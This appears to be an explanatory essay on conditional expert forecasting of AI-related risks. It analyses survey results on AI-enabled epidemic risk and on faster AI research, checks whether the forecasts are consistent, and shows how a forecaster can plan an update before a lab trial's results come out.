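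The median fell from 1.25% to 0.4% when forecasters assumed safeguards against misuse of the models and mandatory screening by companies that make DNA to order. Whether the 1.5% applies to the present therefore depends on which protections exist, as well as on whether AI has passed the test.

### Do the numbers fit together?

The law of total probability connects an overall forecast to its conditional parts. If *p* is the chance that the condition is met, then:

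Overall risk = *p* × (risk if the condition is met) + (1 − *p*) × (risk if it isn't)

The Forecasting Research Institute labels the 0.3% "unconditionally" in a chart, so it is the overall risk and already includes the possibility that AI matches the top team by early 2026. An expert who gave 0.3% overall and 1.5% if AI matched the team by then can have given that event at most a 0.3/1.5 = 20% chance. To give it the full 20%, she would have to believe there was no risk if AI fell short. If she gave it a 10% chance, her estimate of the risk if AI fell short would be 0.17%, and at 5% it would be 0.24%.

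These figures are plausible for someone who expected the result after 2030, so the study passes this test. But experts could have read the first question differently and answered 0.3% for the risk if AI stayed as it was. In that case the 20% limit would not apply, and a 10% chance of meeting the condition would bring their overall risk estimate to 0.42%.

A failed test would not have proved much, because medians don't have to fit together even when every individual's answers do. Here are three invented experts:

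| | Chance condition is met | Risk if met | Risk if not met | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 50% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.20% |
| Expert B | 50% | 2% | 0.2% | 1.10% |
| Expert C | 5% | 2% | 0.2% | 0.29% |
| Median | 50% | 2% | 0.2% | 0.29% |

Each expert's answers are consistent with one another, but putting the first three medians into the formula gives an overall risk of 1.1%, almost four times the median in the last column. Organisers should therefore check each person's answers before combining them. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, did something similar in a smaller survey, alerting participants to clear errors and inconsistencies and letting them revise their answers.

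Consistency checks matter more for forecasts like these because outcomes will rarely test them. If the true risk of an epidemic is either 0.3% or 1.5% a year, the probability of a year without one is 99.7% or 98.5%. The likelihood ratio is 0.988, so it would take about 57 consecutive years without an epidemic to halve the odds of the higher figure.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) contrasts biology with cybersecurity, where experts can draw on decades of recorded incidents. Experts in biology have to reason about attacks that have never happened, and the paper gives this as a reason to train participants in calibration and explore their disagreements carefully.

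### Risk forecasts before and after the laboratory trial

The people who predicted the results of Active Site's trial also forecast the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. The question was close to the one in the earlier study. Three months later, when the forecasters knew the trial's results, Parry and colleagues asked most of them again.

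The median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Of the 65 people who answered both surveys, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and their median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

They had also said how they would react to a repeat of the trial with newer models:

| Imagined result of a repeat | Median risk of an outbreak in 2028 |
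|---|---|
| 5% of novices with models finish the core tasks | 0.3% |
| 25% finish with models, 5% without | 0.7% |
| 50% finish with models | 1.3% |

So a fivefold increase in success went with roughly a doubling of risk. This is sensible because much of the risk does not depend on novices. "Human-caused" included accidents, such as a leak from a professional laboratory. If half of the 0.3% came from causes unrelated to the trial, a result that eliminated the rest would still leave 0.15%.

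The reaction to the real result seems to have been a little weak compared with the reaction to the hypothetical ones. The median forecaster had expected 27% of the model group to finish, and 5% did. That surprise changed the median risk by a factor of 1.5, while a similar difference in the imagined repeats, between 25% and 5%, changed it by a factor of 2.3. There are good reasons for the smaller change. The hypothetical results concerned 2026 models, which are better evidence about 2028 than mid-2025 models are, and a median can move differently from individual forecasts.

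The forecasters who had predicted the trial best should have changed their risk estimates least. But six of the 15 most accurate forecasters lowered theirs, the same share as in the whole group (40%), and their median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. This is possibly because participants in the second survey had also seen each other's forecasts. Their answers became much less spread out, and the survey can't separate the effect of the trial from that of seeing other people's forecasts.

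Comparing the two studies raises a more troubling possibility, that people told to imagine a dramatic result overstate how much it would change their minds. In early 2025, experts said that the risk would be 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists. Active Site approached the institute about the second study in August 2025, four months after o3 had been shown to do this, yet the new panel's first median was still 0.3%. But the two panels had different members, some in the second may not have heard about o3, and others may have expected safeguards to offset the danger.

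The two panels' forecasts agree more closely when they are tied to what people can do. The first panel gave 1.25% if half of non-experts could make influenza virus, and the second gave 1.3% if half of the trial's participants finished the core tasks. The tasks differ, but most of the second panel thought success at one would correlate strongly with success at the other.

For now the panel doesn't expect anything like that. Even for a repeat in 2030, three-quarters of the forecasts for the model group were 15% or lower. If a repeat in 2026 found the 7% that the median forecaster expects, the panel should hardly change its forecasts. A result of 25% would shock the panel, and its members have already said roughly how they would interpret it.

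### METR's pilot survey on AI research

METR and the Forecasting Research Institute applied the same approach to the pace of AI research. In a 2025 pilot, eight people with experience forecasting AI and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast. This meant that *effective compute* would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute combines the growth in computing power with improvements in methods. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and its methods need half as much power for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold.

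| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| No condition | 20% | 8% |
| AI does better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The superforecasters' odds rose by a factor of 2.5 under the condition, while the experts' hardly changed. The gap between the groups shrank from 12 points to 2.5, and METR concludes that seeing how AI does on such projects would resolve most of the disagreement.

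That seems right if AI succeeds. If it fails, the groups could move further apart. Suppose the superforecasters gave the condition a 30% chance. For their forecasts after success and failure to have a weighted average of 8%, the forecast after failure would have to be 3.7%. The experts' forecast would stay near 20% unless they had been almost certain that AI would succeed. This is only a rough guide because it uses medians, but it shows why organisers should also ask what people would think if the condition were not met.

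Both groups thought they would learn little from AI beating humans on RE-Bench's day-long problems. Many already expected this by 2027, and one participant described such a score as close to a baseline scenario. Others doubted that the benchmark captured the novelty and open-ended planning that research needs. A forecaster should distinguish these reasons, because a failure on RE-Bench would be informative to someone who expected success but not to someone who doubts the benchmark's relevance.

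The conditions did not bring the groups' forecasts of what would follow from faster progress closer together. The survey's four extreme events included a halving or doubling of the world's energy use within a year. The experts' medians were above 18% for all four, and the superforecasters' were below 0.5%. The gap remained even when everyone assumed a tenfold acceleration. The written reasons suggest that the experts mostly took a threefold acceleration to mean that artificial general intelligence had arrived, while the superforecasters were divided on this. The two groups may therefore have been forecasting the consequences of different events.

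There were 18 participants, and some of their answers differed by several orders of magnitude, so one or two people could move a median a long way. Only one of the eight experts had a doctorate in computer science, and METR says these experts don't represent AI experts in general.

### Planning an update

A forecaster can use the same method on her own. Suppose she still gives a 20% chance that AI will halve project times, and Active Site is about to repeat its trial. Before the results come out, she writes down what might happen:

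| Effect on novices' completion rate | Chance of this result | Her forecast afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No clear difference | 60% | 17% |
| Roughly doubles | 30% | 23% |
| Triples or more | 10% | 29% |

The forecasts in the last column, weighted by their chances, average 20%, which matches her current forecast. If they averaged 25%, she would have to change either that forecast or one of the rows. The exercise also shows in advance that no result from this trial will settle the question.

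The conditions have to be precise enough for someone else to check. In the 2025 study, the condition "matches the best of five teams on this test" was precise enough that the institute could say within months that it had been met. Righetti ties one level of concern to a randomised trial in which AI raises the share of science graduates who complete a defined laboratory task by 10 percentage points. Active Site's trial had different tasks and participants, so it can't show for certain whether AI has reached that level. But the plausible range for the difference between its groups went up to only about 6 points, which suggests that mid-2025 models had not reached it.

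She should note next to each result which link it informs. The trial tests whether models help beginners with work done by hand, not how much trained biologists gain or whether funding and equipment could keep up. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, experts do this formally. They estimate a value for each part of a risk model at each level of AI capability, so a test result changes only the parts it informs.

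Righetti's model splits the yearly risk of an epidemic started by a lone attacker into six factors, including the share of people who could do the laboratory work. In a scenario where AI gives far more help with laboratory work and planning, the number of capable people rises 11-fold, but the risk rises only sevenfold, from 0.15% to about 1% a year. Part of that increase comes from assuming that more people would try. If only the science graduates' laboratory success rate changed, from 1% to 10%, expected deaths would stay below 10,000 a year, compared with 14,000 in the full scenario. Eleven reviewers' median estimates of the two risks were somewhat lower, at 0.1% and 0.6%, but the reviewers had read a draft of the report first and may have anchored on its figures.

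Once the result is out, the forecaster compares her new forecast with the one she planned. Suppose completion doubled and she is now inclined to say 35% instead of the planned 23%. She may have learned other things since she made the plan, and a second forecast recorded just before the results would show how much of the change came from those. Or the trial may have revealed something her table didn't cover, such as Rodriguez and colleagues' finding that many novices had followed unworkable plans, which affects what to expect from newer models. In that case she is right to depart from the plan. If she can't find any such reason, 35% is probably an overreaction to a striking headline.

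Organisers can make the same comparison for a whole panel. TIME reported in 2025 that the Forecasting Research Institute planned to survey the same experts again, to see whether their estimates had risen as the experts had said they would. In such a survey, organisers should first ask the experts whether they knew that o3 had matched the top team, because an expert who hadn't heard would have had no reason to change her forecast.
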